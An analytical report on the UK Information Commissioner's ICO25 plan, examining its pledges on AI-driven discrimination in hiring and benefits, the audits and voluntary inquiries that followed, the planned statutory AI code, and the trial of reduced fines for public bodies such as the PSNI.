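# The UK Information Commissioner's ICO25 plan and its priority on AI-driven discrimination

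## What ICO25 promised on AI and discrimination

ICO25 was the strategic plan of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator of data protection and freedom of information until 30 September 2026. John Edwards, then Information Commissioner, launched it in July 2022 to cover the three years to 2025. In it, the ICO named AI-driven discrimination as a harm to act on, meaning unfair treatment of people, especially vulnerable groups, by automated systems in matters such as hiring or financial support. The ICO still treated ICO25 as its current strategy when it consulted on a successor in the summer of 2026.

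### How a data protection regulator came to deal with discrimination

The ICO enforced the Data Protection Act 2018 and the UK GDPR, the main UK law on the use of personal information. It also oversaw the Freedom of Information Act 2000 and rules on environmental information and electronic marketing. It had duties under 11 legal frameworks in all and answered to Parliament for the results. It could give advice, publish guidance, audit an organisation, order a change of practice, impose a fine and, for some offences, prosecute. Its remit covered government and business, including benefits departments and recruitment firms.

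None of these laws exists mainly to prevent discrimination, but discrimination by AI can fall under them when the AI uses personal data. Software that ranks job applicants or flags a benefit claim for checking uses information about identifiable people, and the UK GDPR requires organisations to use such information lawfully, fairly and transparently. The ICO's *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?* defines fairness as handling people's data in ways they would reasonably expect and avoiding unjustified adverse effects on them. In the ICO's view, any use of personal data in AI that leads to unjust discrimination breaches the fairness principle.

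The ICO says that under the same body of law, organisations must also design their systems to protect people's rights, including the right to non-discrimination, and that any formal assessment of a system's risks should cover discrimination. The UK GDPR notes that profiling and automated decisions can lead to discrimination, and organisations should take technical and organisational measures to prevent it.

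In one of the ICO's examples, a bank trains a credit-scoring model on its past borrowers and finds in testing that the model tends to give women lower scores. The training data may contain too few women, so that the model fits men's repayment patterns and may underrate women even if the women in the data repaid more reliably. Or the data may reflect years of prejudiced lending. Deleting the gender column will not necessarily help, because other details, such as occupation, can act as a proxy for gender.

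The Equality Act 2010, a separate law, protects people from direct and indirect discrimination by employers and service providers, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. The ICO, for example in *How do we ensure fairness in AI?*, refers organisations with questions about that Act to another regulator, the Equality and Human Rights Commission. Under ICO25, the ICO could therefore pursue a discriminatory hiring tool only through what the tool did with applicants' data. The same system can be lawful under one law and unlawful under the other. The bank's model might be lawful under the Equality Act if the bank can show that using it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Fairness in data protection law also extends to groups that the Equality Act does not protect.

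The UK GDPR also has specific rules on solely automated decisions: those with legal or similarly significant effects on a person, made without meaningful human involvement. The law firm Freshfields, in Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked*, describes the original rule, Article 22, as largely prohibiting them. An organisation needed one of a few grounds, such as the person's explicit consent. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 and removed that requirement for most personal data. An organisation may now let software decide alone if it provides four safeguards:

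- information for the person about the decision;
- a way to make representations about it;
- a way to obtain human intervention;
- a way to contest the outcome.

Stricter conditions still apply to "special category" data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. The organisation needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contractual need or legal authority. The lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and does not apply to earlier decisions, so the old, stricter rule was in force throughout the three years that ICO25 was meant to cover.

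Both the old rule and the new one depend heavily on what counts as meaningful human involvement. If a recruiter approves a software ranking without really considering it, the decision may still be solely automated. If the recruiter properly weighs each application, these rules don't apply, though the fairness principle still does. The 2025 Act lets ministers decide by regulation which cases count as meaningful human involvement.

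### The launch and the consultation

Edwards became Information Commissioner in January 2022. He began with what Biometric Update's *UK data regulator ICO sets out plan to be recognized and used* describes as a six-month listening tour, gathering views from organisations and interest groups across the four nations of the UK. The ICO then launched the draft plan on 14 July at Woburn House in London.

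Edwards (2022), in *John Edwards speech introducing ICO25*, presented the plan as a way to choose what the ICO would not do. Its remit touched every part of life, but it lacked the resources to cover everything: "Each investigation picked up represents one not started." Edwards's most important objective was to safeguard and empower people, and the ICO would concentrate on problems that disproportionately affected vulnerable or disadvantaged groups. One example was AI tools for screening job applicants, because Edwards worried about their effect on people who might have had no part in developing them, such as neurodiverse people and people from ethnic minorities.

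The speech contained a second pledge, to business. Edwards had challenged ICO staff to save businesses at least £100 million over three years. In its press release the ICO listed how it would do so:

- publish its internal training materials;
- build a database of the advice it had given;
- produce templates for compliance;
- host a forum where organisations could discuss compliance;
- develop basic data protection training for small and medium-sized firms;
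- set up an early advice service for innovators, called iAdvice.

Computer Weekly's *ICO wants to 'empower people through information'* pointed out on the day that the business-friendly emphasis was in line with the government's proposals for reforming the regulator. Edwards described help for business as a means to an end: "We help business to help people." The pledge to business was easier to check than the one to vulnerable people because it came with a sum of money, a period and a list of services. For vulnerable people, Edwards gave no comparable figure and said only that the ICO would measure its success by its impact on people's lives.

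The ICO organised the plan around four lasting aims, which it set out in the ICO's *Strategic enduring objectives*:

1. Safeguard and empower people, particularly the most vulnerable.
2. Empower responsible innovation and sustainable economic growth.
3. Promote openness, transparency and accountability, mainly through freedom of information.
4. Develop the ICO's own culture, capability and capacity.

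The commitments on AI sit under the first two.

The public consultation ran from 14 July to 22 September 2022 and drew 52 survey responses, spread fairly evenly between public authorities, private businesses, individuals and the third sector. The ICO reported that 75% agreed with its stated purpose, 77% with the four objectives and 67% with the proposed performance measures. The main complaint, made in seven comments, was that the plan leaned too far towards making life easier for business. A few respondents also wanted tougher language than "empower". The ICO replied that protecting individuals and supporting business were complementary, and that it had a statutory responsibility to consider economic growth. It adjusted some wording and expanded the performance measures.

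These figures are weak evidence of how much support the work on AI had. The ICO called the 52 responses a relatively small sample, and it had specifically invited comments on its purpose, objectives and performance measures rather than individual projects. Its summary of the survey includes no comment about AI or algorithms.

### The promises in the first action plan

The ICO set out the detail in yearly action plans, the first of which ran from October 2022 to October 2023. In its *Annual action plan*, the ICO promised to be accountable for the listed actions and to report progress in its annual report of July 2023. Most of the AI commitments in the table come from the chapter on the public, *Safeguard and empower the public, particularly vulnerable groups*. The last two come from the chapter on business, *Empower responsible innovation and sustainable economic growth*.

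| Subject | What the ICO undertook to do | Definite product |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Investigate concerns about algorithms that sift job applications | None |
| Fairness in AI | Refresh its guidance for AI developers on treating people and their information fairly | Guidance |
| Biometric technologies | Set out expectations with industry, and investigate how organisations use the technologies | Expectations, in no stated form |
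| Benefits | Look at the use of algorithms within the benefits system | None |
| Guidance pipeline | Publish a list of planned guidance, including guidance on AI and biometrics | The list, and the guidance on it |
| Emerging technologies | Focus on areas such as biometrics, facial recognition, AI and algorithms, and set out its views with other digital regulators | Views, in no stated form |

The ICO warned that AI-driven discrimination "can have damaging consequences for people's lives", such as being rejected for a job or not getting financial support to which a person is entitled. It then promised to be "investigating concerns" that algorithms used to sift job applications could be harming the job prospects of people from diverse backgrounds. This was firmer than the July press release, in which the ICO spoke only of "considering" the impact of AI in recruitment. But the commitment was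 still open-ended, because the ICO did not say how many tools it would examine, whose they would be, or whether it would publish its findings. It could have kept the promise with either a binding order against a software supplier or a private inquiry that led to nothing.

The promise on guidance is much easier to check, because guidance is published. The ICO met it in March 2023, about five months into the action plan, by adding material on fairness to its *Guidance on AI and data protection* (2023). Such guidance explains to developers how the ICO interprets the law. The promised investigations were meant to establish whether systems already in use treat people fairly, which guidance does not do.

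The ICO made its weakest commitment on benefits. It said it would be "looking at the use of algorithms within the benefits system", which did not commit it to any method, finding or publication. It listed this work under deprivation, among cost-of-living issues such as gambling advertisements and predatory marketing calls. That placement is slightly odd, because lost financial support was one of the ICO's two examples of AI-driven discrimination. Most of the organisations involved were also public bodies, for which Edwards had announced a policy of fewer and smaller fines in June 2022.

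Biometric technologies identify or analyse people by their physical or behavioural characteristics. The ICO named gait analysis, facial recognition, iris scanning and fingerprint recognition. It saw "immense promise" in biometrics but singled out emotion recognition, which tries to infer people's feelings, because it can discriminate against certain vulnerable groups. The ICO committed to working with industry to set out how organisations should use biometrics, and to investigating existing uses for adverse effects on vulnerable groups. The first commitment implied some kind of published statement, while the second was as open-ended as the promise on hiring.

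None of the six commitments had its own deadline or numerical target. The chapter on the public lists issues on which the ICO would focus "until October 2023", but this was not a deadline for completing any work. The ICO did set a firm date in the chapter on business, where it promised to bring all its operational caseloads within its published service standards by 31 March 2023.

One reasonable defence of the difference is that a regulator can plan how to clear a backlog, whereas the length of an investigation depends partly on what investigators find and how quickly organisations cooperate. This defence is weaker for guidance, since the ICO controlled its own drafting timetable. The ICO also announced "Pace teams", small project groups that would carry out its discretionary work within set limits of time and cost and publish their expected timescales. Those timescales could have supplied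 the missing dates, but the ICO did not say in the action plan whether the teams would take on the AI work.

Fraser Sampson, then the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, found the online consultation form too short and wrote to the ICO separately. Sampson's office published the *Letter from the Commissioner to the ICO25 consultation team* (2022) on 3 October, as the action plan's year began. Sampson wrote that the "acid test" of the ICO's ambitions would be whether "tangible, measurable evidence" bore them out.

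Sampson doubted that the ICO had the staff to succeed, saying that experience indicated staff already covered more subjects than they could manage, so the ICO "parked" pressing topics and its expertise did not reach users in time. In the letter, Sampson welcomed the planned guidance on biometrics but asked for more, because the ICO's plans covered general uses of data, while the police and other law enforcement bodies work under different parts of the Data Protection Act.

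Sampson gave no staffing figures to support the point about capacity. Sampson's office also had a stake in the argument, because a bill then under consideration would have abolished it and left the ICO to fill much of the gap. But the concern about resources did not depend on that bill alone. Edwards had made a similar point at the launch, saying that every new investigation meant giving up another.

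Edwards resigned in June 2026 after a workplace investigation found a "case to answer", as Civil Service World reported in *John Edwards resigns as information commissioner after investigation finds 'case to answer'* (2026). On 30 September, the Information Commission took over the ICO's functions, with the same role and powers but a board instead of a single commissioner, according to the DCMS announcement *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

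## What the inquiries into hiring and benefits algorithms found

The ICO followed up its promises on hiring and benefits with three main pieces of work. It reported on benefits algorithms in January 2023, audited makers of recruitment software in 2023 and 2024, and questioned employers who used such software in 2025. All three relied on the cooperation of the organisations involved.

### The audits of recruitment software

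The ICO began its promised investigation of algorithms that sift job applications with consensual audits, which are inspections that organisations agree to and that result in recommendations. Between August 2023 and May 2024, ICO auditors examined companies that develop or supply AI recruitment tools, reading policies and system specifications and interviewing privacy and technical staff. Some of the tools searched databases for potential candidates, while others scored CVs and interview answers or assessed people through games. The auditors excluded generative AI and biometric tools, so they did not cover emotion recognition, which the ICO had named as a concern in ICO25.

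The auditors made 296 recommendations, according to the ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (November 2024). The companies accepted 97% of them in full and 3% in part.

Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. One company built a database from job networking sites and data vendors, guessed people's gender and ethnicity from their names and other profile details, and let recruiters filter those groups in or out of its suggestions. The ICO considered this unlikely to be fair or to have an appropriate lawful basis. The company had not itself tested its search tool for bias, and an outside organisation had tested it only on artificial data.

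Other suppliers guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity to check their tools for bias. Many suppliers used the "four-fifths rule", which requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. If a tool puts forward 50% of men and 35% of women, the rate for women is 70% of the rate for men, so the tool fails.

This check depends on knowing which group each applicant belongs to. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply and the software mislabels one in five of each. The measured rate for "men" falls to 47% and the rate for "women" rises to 38%, because each group now includes some members of the other. The ratio becomes about 0.81, so the same tool now passes.

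Those numbers are only an illustration, but the auditors found that suppliers generally could not show that their inferred data was accurate enough to reduce bias effectively. Very few had adequately assessed the risk that their tests would miss bias. Suppliers could infer only gender, ethnicity and age, and only in broad categories. Disability was therefore missing from these checks, although Edwards had named neurodiverse applicants as a concern at the launch of ICO25. Candidates often did not know that a company had inferred anything about them. The ICO recommended collecting accurate information lawfully instead, for example through an optional survey.

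Even with accurate data, passing the four-fifths test would not prove that a tool is lawful in the UK. The threshold comes from US guidelines. In an article republished by WiredGov as *Six things to consider when using algorithms for employment decisions*, the ICO explained that UK equality law is less prescriptive and suggests a case-by-case assessment.

The auditors also found a supplier that had launched its tool without a planned accuracy test, on the basis that it was "at least better than random". The tool's grades were only indicative, and recruiters could change them. The ICO said that being better than random would not usually be enough for a tool that made decisions alone. All the tools in the audits were designed to support human recruiters, and the ICO warned recruiters not to treat the scores as decisions.

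The 97% figure measures what companies agreed to do, not what they did. The ICO checked progress at companies with significant outstanding risks and confirmed that they had worked towards carrying out its recommendations. One supplier, Sapia.ai, says in *ICO Recommendations for AI Tools in Recruitment* that in late 2023 it stopped inferring sensitive characteristics from names, a change that matches one of the ICO's main recommendations. The auditors examined suppliers rather than hiring results, so none of this shows how many applicants lost opportunities because of the tools.

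### How employers used the software

In June 2025 the ICO published an AI and biometrics strategy that kept automated decisions as a priority. In *Our plan of action*, the ICO promised to scrutinise major employers and recruitment platforms, publish its findings and hold employers to account if they failed to respect people's information rights.

The main result was the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published on 31 March 2026, which drew on evidence from more than 30 employers who spoke to the ICO voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO had contacted 37 employers, according to its *Introduction* to the findings. It looked for employers to contact through web searches and customer case studies on software suppliers' websites, then checked the employers' privacy notices or careers pages for signs of automation. It held 16 meetings and 21 discussions by correspondence. Some employers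 demonstrated their tools or provided risk assessments.

Most employers thought it unlikely that they were making solely automated decisions, but the ICO concluded that 16 of them probably were. It sent all 16 recommendations, and all agreed to act. The ICO had deliberately approached employers likely to use automated tools, so its findings don't show how common the practice is across the economy. A separate survey of 1,000 UK recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, provides some evidence that it is common, as 37% automated rejections entirely.

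Many employers had not fully assessed whether their processing was fair or its results were biased, although a few carried out regular reviews. The ICO's *Fairness, bias and discrimination* describes one employer that used a chat-based assessment that marked applicants red, amber or green. A red score did not formally rule anyone out, but the employer did not track how often reviewers offered jobs to applicants with red scores, so it could not tell whether reviewers ever overruled the software.

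The ICO described the exercise as voluntary engagement, "not an audit or investigation". It named no employers or tools, and it did not examine what happened to applicants or fully explore how accurate the tools were. The findings are therefore good evidence that safeguards were missing, but they cannot show whether employers rejected people unfairly because of race, sex or disability.

In its first contacts with employers, the ICO looked for solely automated decisions but did not specifically ask which legal ground employers relied on to make them, because the law was changing and it wanted to avoid confusion. But the old rule, which required such a ground, was still in force when the ICO gathered this evidence.

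### When a CV score becomes a solely automated decision

The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) describes a system that scores applications and may reject those below a threshold before a recruiter sees them. For example, if software scores CVs out of 100 against the job profile and the pass mark is 40, it may reject an applicant who gets 35.

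The test in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* is whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. The answer depends on what happens to the CV after scoring:

| What happens to the CV that scored 35 | Meaningful human involvement? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The software sends a rejection | No | The employer must provide the safeguards for solely automated decisions |
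| A manager glances at the score and clicks "reject" | No | The same safeguards apply |
| A recruiter reads the CV, weighs it against the score and is free to put the applicant through | Yes | Those safeguards do not apply, but the general rules on fairness and transparency do |

The middle row follows one of the ICO's case studies. Managers had been trained to review every candidate, but they concentrated on those marked green and only glanced at those marked red. The ICO therefore treated the rejections of candidates marked red as solely automated. Candidates with high scores might still have received proper human consideration, so the same tool can make some decisions while only supporting others. People chose the scoring criteria, but that does not make the rejections any less automated, because they chose them before anyone applied.

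In the first two cases, the applicant could use the safeguards to point out information the software missed, such as relevant experience, and to have a person review the rejection. The employer must also give information about that specific decision, so a general privacy notice is not enough. The ICO's *Transparency and safeguards* describes one employer that said only that screening "may be automated", and another that told applicants they could ask for human intervention but had no way of handling their requests.

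Employers can avoid these safeguards by having someone properly consider all 1,000 CVs, but that loses much of the time the software saves. If they provide the safeguards, a person has to review a decision only when an applicant asks. Employers told the ICO that rejected candidates rarely queried decisions, and the ICO could not explain why. The low number of queries is weak evidence that applicants were satisfied, since many would not have known that software had made the decision.

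The ICO's *Key findings* says that yes-or-no screening questions, such as whether an applicant has the right to work in the UK, do not produce a "decision" in this sense, because the system applies a fixed rule without analysing the applicant. That seems reasonable for a legal requirement, but the ICO also included questions about skills that an employer considers necessary. An employer could perhaps avoid the safeguards by turning part of a score into a fixed requirement, even though a rejected applicant would be no better off.

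### The inquiry into benefits algorithms

The ICO finished its work on benefits much earlier, about three months into the first action plan. Stephen Bonner, then a deputy commissioner, announced the result in a blog post, *Addressing concerns on the use of AI by local authorities* (Bonner, 2023). He wrote that the ICO had consulted software suppliers, 11 local authorities and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which administers most of the benefits system.

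Bonner reported no evidence that algorithms had harmed claimants or cost them money. The ICO believed that people were meaningfully involved before any final decision on entitlement. Many suppliers said their products were simple algorithms for reducing paperwork rather than AI.

The sample was small. The ICO chose the 11 authorities through a risk assessment that considered geography and the size of their benefits workload, and Bonner called them representative. For comparison, the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained data from just over 300 councils and council-owned housing associations. About a quarter said they had recently used algorithms to assess benefit claims, according to Ropes & Gray's *Apparent profiling of benefit claimants sparks privacy concerns*.

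In August 2023, the ICO (2023) released part of its *Inquiry closure record* in response to a freedom of information request. The record covers the inquiry, which staff called Operation Letton. Staff questioned suppliers first, then used the answers to draft questions for councils. They used no regulatory powers and ended the inquiry with letters of advice. They acknowledged concerns about bias but found no evidence to support them.

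The released passages describe questions about the part algorithms played in decisions, but no comparison of results between groups of claimants. The ICO withheld other passages and its letter to the DWP, so it may have made such a comparison, though Bonner did not mention one. If it did not, the finding means only that the organisations' answers had not revealed discrimination. Bias in a risk score can be undetectable in any single case and appear only when someone compares error rates across thousands of claims.

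The DWP nevertheless cited the inquiry in its 2022–23 annual report, saying the ICO had "found" sufficient and meaningful human involvement in the processes it examined. This was a firmer claim than Bonner's statement, which described the ICO's understanding.

Human involvement in the final decision also offers only limited protection, because someone whose payment stops during a check can suffer before anyone makes that decision. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, said the DWP used automated technologies to process advance payments of universal credit, the main working-age benefit, and to investigate or suspend payments. Counsel's *Good decision making* describes another DWP scheme that gives every housing benefit recipient a risk score and sends councils a list of people to review.

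Later evidence was less reassuring than the ICO's conclusion. In 2024 the DWP said that its own fairness assessment raised no "immediate concerns of discrimination", according to Think Digital Partners' *DWP criticised for lack of transparency around automation and AI use* (2024). The DWP withheld the details, saying they could help fraudsters. That December, the Guardian reported on an internal DWP analysis from February 2024, released under freedom of information law. The analysis had found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality in which people the model for universal credit advances selected for investigation.

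The analysis shows why asking organisations how they use an algorithm is not enough to rule out bias. It does not show that the ICO missed the same problem a year earlier. Such a difference also does not prove unlawful discrimination, and a member of staff still made the final decision on each claim.

### The case for and against voluntary inquiries

Voluntary engagement gave the ICO useful access to employers' software and internal records. Some of what employers disclosed was against their interests, since it led the ICO to conclude that 16 of them were probably making solely automated decisions. The approach was also reasonably quick, as the ICO published its findings on employers about a year after it began gathering evidence and could recommend changes without first proving a breach in each case. When it withheld material from the benefits inquiry, it argued that disclosing confidential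 information would make organisations less willing to cooperate in future.

The usual objection is that the worst offenders can decline to take part. This is a serious problem for the audits, because the ICO's description of its method doesn't give the number of companies audited or the number that refused. It seems less serious for the discussions with employers, because the ICO contacted 37 and its meetings and exchanges by correspondence add up to the same number, though the employers still largely controlled what the ICO saw.

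The lack of sanctions is a stronger objection. The ICO's accounts of its hiring work mention no fine, enforcement notice or formal investigation over a hiring algorithm. DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (April 2026) described enforcement only as a possibility. Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (August 2026) warned businesses of fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but cited no hiring case. The ICO may have an investigation it has not announced, but employers are probably not much deterred by penalties they have never seen imposed over a hiring algorithm.

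The anonymity of the 16 employers further weakens accountability, because a rejected applicant cannot tell whether one of these employers handled their application and so cannot use the ICO's findings to challenge the result.

The two hiring exercises suggest that voluntary work was better at finding problems than at correcting them. In 2024 the ICO told recruiters not to reject people on scores alone when a tool was not designed for that. In 2025 it found employers apparently doing so. The comparison is imperfect because the audits dealt directly with suppliers, not these employers, but it suggests that published recommendations had limited reach.

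### From guidance to a statutory code

The fairness guidance that the ICO updated in March 2023 was similarly limited because it did not itself bind anyone. The audit report refers developers to the guidance's material on testing for discrimination and on fairness at each stage of an AI system's life. Two years after the update, many employers had still not fully assessed the fairness of their tools.

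In its June 2025 strategy, the ICO promised updated guidance on automated decisions and a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making. It also promised to learn from "early adopters" of automated decisions in central government, naming the DWP, and to obtain assurance that departments had appropriate safeguards. Naming the DWP as an early adopter is slightly at odds with the 2023 conclusion that people were meaningfully involved in benefit decisions, unless the ICO was using "automated" more loosely.

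The ICO had planned to consult on the guidance by autumn 2025, but Slaughter and May's *ICO updates on plans for supporting economic growth* reported a delay until winter. The consultation ran from 31 March to 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026). In August, Arnold & Porter still expected the final version that summer.

The code will carry more weight. Regulations that took effect on 12 May 2026 require the ICO to prepare it and to cover children's data in it. The regulations place no new duties on businesses, but Arnold & Porter expect that courts will have to take the finished code into account in relevant cases and that the ICO will have to consider it when enforcing the law. The ICO had said that the code would cover bias and discrimination, transparency, and how people can seek redress.

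In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* described UK regulation of AI as patchy and said that developers had too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations using their systems. The ICO's auditors had also seen some suppliers try to pass all responsibility for compliance to recruiters. A code on personal data can explain who is responsible under data protection law, but only Parliament could change the underlying duties.

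The expected date for the code has also moved. In spring 2026, Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* expected publication later that year. By August, Arnold & Porter did not expect the code to take effect until 2027. The work passed to the Information Commission on 30 September. On 2 November, Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026) still listed an article on what to expect from it.

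## The trial of lower fines for public bodies

A council or government department that broke data protection law during ICO25 was unlikely to face a large fine. On 30 June 2022, two weeks before the plan's launch, the ICO published an open letter from Edwards to public authorities. Edwards wrote that for the next two years the ICO would fine them only in "the most egregious cases" and use its discretion to reduce the effect of fines on the public. This policy became known as the public sector approach.

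### The argument for lower fines

Edwards doubted that large fines on their own deterred public bodies as much as they deterred companies. When a company pays a fine, its shareholders lose money and can hold the directors responsible. A public body has no shareholders and pays out of its budget for services. The people who lose those services are often those whose information it mishandled. "In effect, people affected by a breach get punished twice," Edwards wrote. If a hospital leaks patients' records and pays the fine from its care budget, the same patients may wait longer for treatment.

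In place of fines, the ICO would issue more public reprimands and use its other powers more, including enforcement notices. It would also publish the amount it would otherwise have fined, so that other organisations could learn from the case, and work with senior officials to prevent breaches. In return, Edwards expected senior leaders to engage with the ICO and public bodies to invest time, money and resources in data protection. He promised to "look again" if the improvements he hoped for did not appear, but set no target for judging them.

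The argument that fines punish victims twice fits some public bodies better than others. In an interview for the ICO's *Post-implementation review* (2024) of the trial, the DWP said that a fine would not have directly affected its frontline services, because it has a legal duty to serve everyone who qualifies and the money would ultimately come from the Treasury. Fines are paid to the Treasury, so a fine on a central government department stays within government, whereas a fine on a devolved administration does not return to that nation's budget. The case for leniency is therefore arguably weakest for central departments, yet the largest fine the ICO chose not to impose was £10.03 million, on the Department for Education, which had let an outside company use a database of learning records for commercial purposes.

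### What the ICO counted

The ICO dated its review September 2024 and published it on 9 December. The review was done by the ICO's own economists, who had not helped to design or run the trial. They used surveys, workshops, interviews and enforcement records, and gathered views from over 150 people outside the ICO, mainly data protection officers (the staff who advise organisations on compliance) and chief operating officers. They also consulted or studied over 30 data protection regulators abroad. Among European countries with the GDPR, 37% of regulators did not fine public authorities at all, 33% imposed reduced fines and 27% treated them like other organisations, so the British policy was not unusual.

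The ICO issued about 77 reprimands during the trial, and 60 of them (roughly 80%) went to public bodies. That was 54% more than the 39 it had issued to public bodies in the previous two years, although the pandemic had affected that earlier period. The ICO also began publishing its reprimands. Freedom of information requests by the data protection specialist Jon Baines revealed that, before the trial, it had kept most of its reprimands to public bodies private.

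The ICO reported four fines on public bodies, totalling £1.2 million:

| Public body | What went wrong | Fine before the policy | Fine imposed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet Office | Published names and addresses from the New Year Honours list | £500,000 | £50,000 | 90% |
| Tavistock and Portman NHS Foundation Trust | Revealed sensitive data through an error in copying recipients into an email | £784,800 | £78,400 | 90% |
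| Ministry of Defence | Disclosed email addresses of people eligible for its Afghan relocation scheme | £700,000 | £350,000 | 50% |
| Police Service of Northern Ireland (PSNI) | Released data on its entire workforce | £5,600,000 | £750,000 | 87% |

The ICO estimated that fines could have reached £23.2 million without the policy. The four cases above account for £7.6 million of that. The rest comes from eight cases in which the ICO issued a reprimand instead of a fine, and the Department for Education alone makes up 43% of the total.

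The estimate is probably too high for the two years of the trial. It includes three cases that ended after June 2024: the PSNI, the London Borough of Hackney and the Electoral Commission. Without them, the comparison is about £15.3 million against £478,400. The higher figures were also only proposals that the organisations could have challenged. In Hackney's case, the ICO withdrew two of its four initial findings before issuing the reprimand.

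### How £5.6 million became £750,000

The ICO applied the discount in the PSNI case. In August 2023, the PSNI received a freedom of information request for the number of officers and staff at each rank or grade. An employee prepared the answer in a spreadsheet and deleted every visible tab except the final table, but missed a hidden worksheet. The file was published on a public website with the surnames, initials, roles and locations of 9,483 officers and staff. Within a week, the PSNI said it was confident that dissident republicans had the data.

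In the ICO's *Penalty Notice Police Service of Northern Ireland* (2024), the ICO calculated the fine using the five steps in its general guidance:

1. **Seriousness.** The legal maximum was £17.5 million. For a highly serious breach, the ICO could start anywhere from 20% to 100% of that. It chose 80%, or £14 million, because the damage was severe and the PSNI had been negligent, but the breach was not intentional.
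2. **Size.** A police force has no turnover, so the ICO used what the PSNI spent on administrative and industrial staff pay, £117 million. For a company with that turnover, the ICO could reduce the figure to between 20% and 50%. It chose 40%.
3. **Starting point.** £17.5 million × 80% × 40% = £5.6 million.
4. **Aggravating and mitigating factors.** The ICO made no change.
5. **Final check.** The ICO concluded that £5.6 million was effective, proportionate and dissuasive.

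The ICO then applied the public sector approach and cut the PSNI's fine from £5.6 million to £750,000, about 13% of the calculated amount. It explained the cut in one short paragraph and gave no formula. This step is harder to justify than the earlier ones because the ICO had already allowed for the PSNI's status as a public body. It had deliberately used administrative spending in its calculation to limit the effect on public services, and had just decided that £5.6 million was no more than necessary. The reductions in the other three cases ranged from 50% to 90%, which doesn't suggest a fixed rule either. A public body could therefore estimate its fine before the discount, but not the amount it would pay.

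The PSNI asked for a further reduction to its fine, which had already been cut by 87% to £750,000. It said the fine would push it over its spending limits for 2023/24, but when the ICO questioned this, the PSNI said it had already set aside £610,000 in that year's accounts and could charge the remaining £140,000 to the next. The ICO refused, saying that it had already considered the effect on the PSNI's resources and that a fine still had to deter. According to Echo Live's *PSNI fined more than €900,000 for ‘egregious’ data breach*, the PSNI said the fine would add to its financial pressures. The reduced fine could therefore still take money from the service whose staff were the victims.

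### What the review could not show

The ICO reduced fines for all public bodies at once, so its economists had no comparison group still facing ordinary fines. They also had little data from before the trial. Complaints about public bodies fell by 3% in the first year and rose by 20% in the second, while reports of data breaches rose by 5% and then by 19%. The ICO did not attribute these changes to the policy. A complaint may not involve a breach of the law, a cyberattack can hit an organisation that has taken reasonable care, and a breach may not be discovered for years. The figures therefore don't show that the policy worked, though they are also poor evidence that it failed.

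The survey evidence on compliance was mixed and came from only 22 data protection officers in central government and devolved administrations. Eight thought that more engagement with the ICO had improved compliance, and eight saw no difference. Nearly half said their organisations had introduced or improved procedures because of the policy. The ICO did not test the officers' judgements against an independent measure of compliance.

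The most concrete evidence concerns a reprimand to the DWP for failing to redact information. The ICO discussed the case with chief operating officers from across government and later asked what they had done about it. Seven of ten departments said they had changed their own processes. This suggests that a reprimand can influence organisations other than its recipient, at least if the ICO raises it with their senior managers.

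The ICO applied lower fines across the public sector but concentrated its extra engagement on central government. Data protection officers in the wider public sector, including the police and health services, more often complained that managers now took them less seriously. Several found it harder to argue for resources. One had avoided publicising the policy within their organisation because staff complied better if they thought a fine was possible.

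This difference is the closest the trial comes to a comparison. It suggests that engagement did more good than lower fines, and that lower fines without engagement may have done some harm. The evidence is only suggestive, because central departments differ from councils and hospitals in many other ways, and the ICO gathered much of the criticism informally. Confusion may also have caused some of the harm. The ICO took 18 months to issue a fine that illustrated what it meant by "egregious", and some public bodies had concluded that it no longer fined them at all.

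Data protection officers generally considered published reprimands a deterrent because senior managers feared damage to their organisation's reputation. But few people may have seen the reprimands. Those published between April 2023 and June 2024 had each received between 345 and 2,790 page views by the end of August 2024, and some of those views may have come from the ICO's own staff.

### The Open Rights Group's criticism

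The Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, criticised the policy shortly before the ICO published its review. In *ICO Alternative Annual Report*, Ohrvik-Stott, Killock and delli Santi (2024) counted one fine, two enforcement notices and 28 reprimands against public bodies in 2023/24. They argued that reprimands did not deter public bodies, citing repeat offenders including the Ministry of Defence. They wanted the ICO to use its full powers unless it could prove that another approach substantially improved compliance.

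The Open Rights Group's (ORG) clearest example concerns people's requests for copies of their own data. Computer Weekly's *ORG urges ICO to revise public sector enforcement approach* reports that Plymouth City Council, Devon and Cornwall Police and Dorset Police each received a "final reprimand" over backlogs that the ICO had been trying to get them to clear since 2018. ORG proposed that Parliament ban the ICO from reprimanding the same organisation twice, so that any further breach would lead to stronger action.

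These backlogs began four years before the trial, so they do not show that lower fines caused the problem or that higher ones would have solved it. But they do show the limits of reprimands, which do not oblige an organisation to change. An enforcement notice requires one to, and Edwards's objection to fines does not apply to it because it takes no money from services. Edwards had promised in the open letter to use these notices more, but the ICO acknowledged in its review that it had used them less than expected, which it attributed partly to the kinds of cases it received.

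Jim Killock, executive director of the Open Rights Group, also connected the policy to AI, saying that public bodies' growing use of it called for strong data protection laws and a strong regulator. In the report, Ohrvik-Stott and colleagues argued that the people most likely to suffer from unlawful uses of data are often less able to take action themselves. They called for a compulsory register of public sector AI systems, partly so that outsiders could question the ICO's decisions not to investigate. They also wanted the ICO to be able to suspend high-risk systems, possibly including automated decisions by public bodies, until the organisations responsible showed that they complied with the law.

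A register could show people that software may have assessed their claims, but it would not reveal bias unless public bodies also had to publish test results for different groups.

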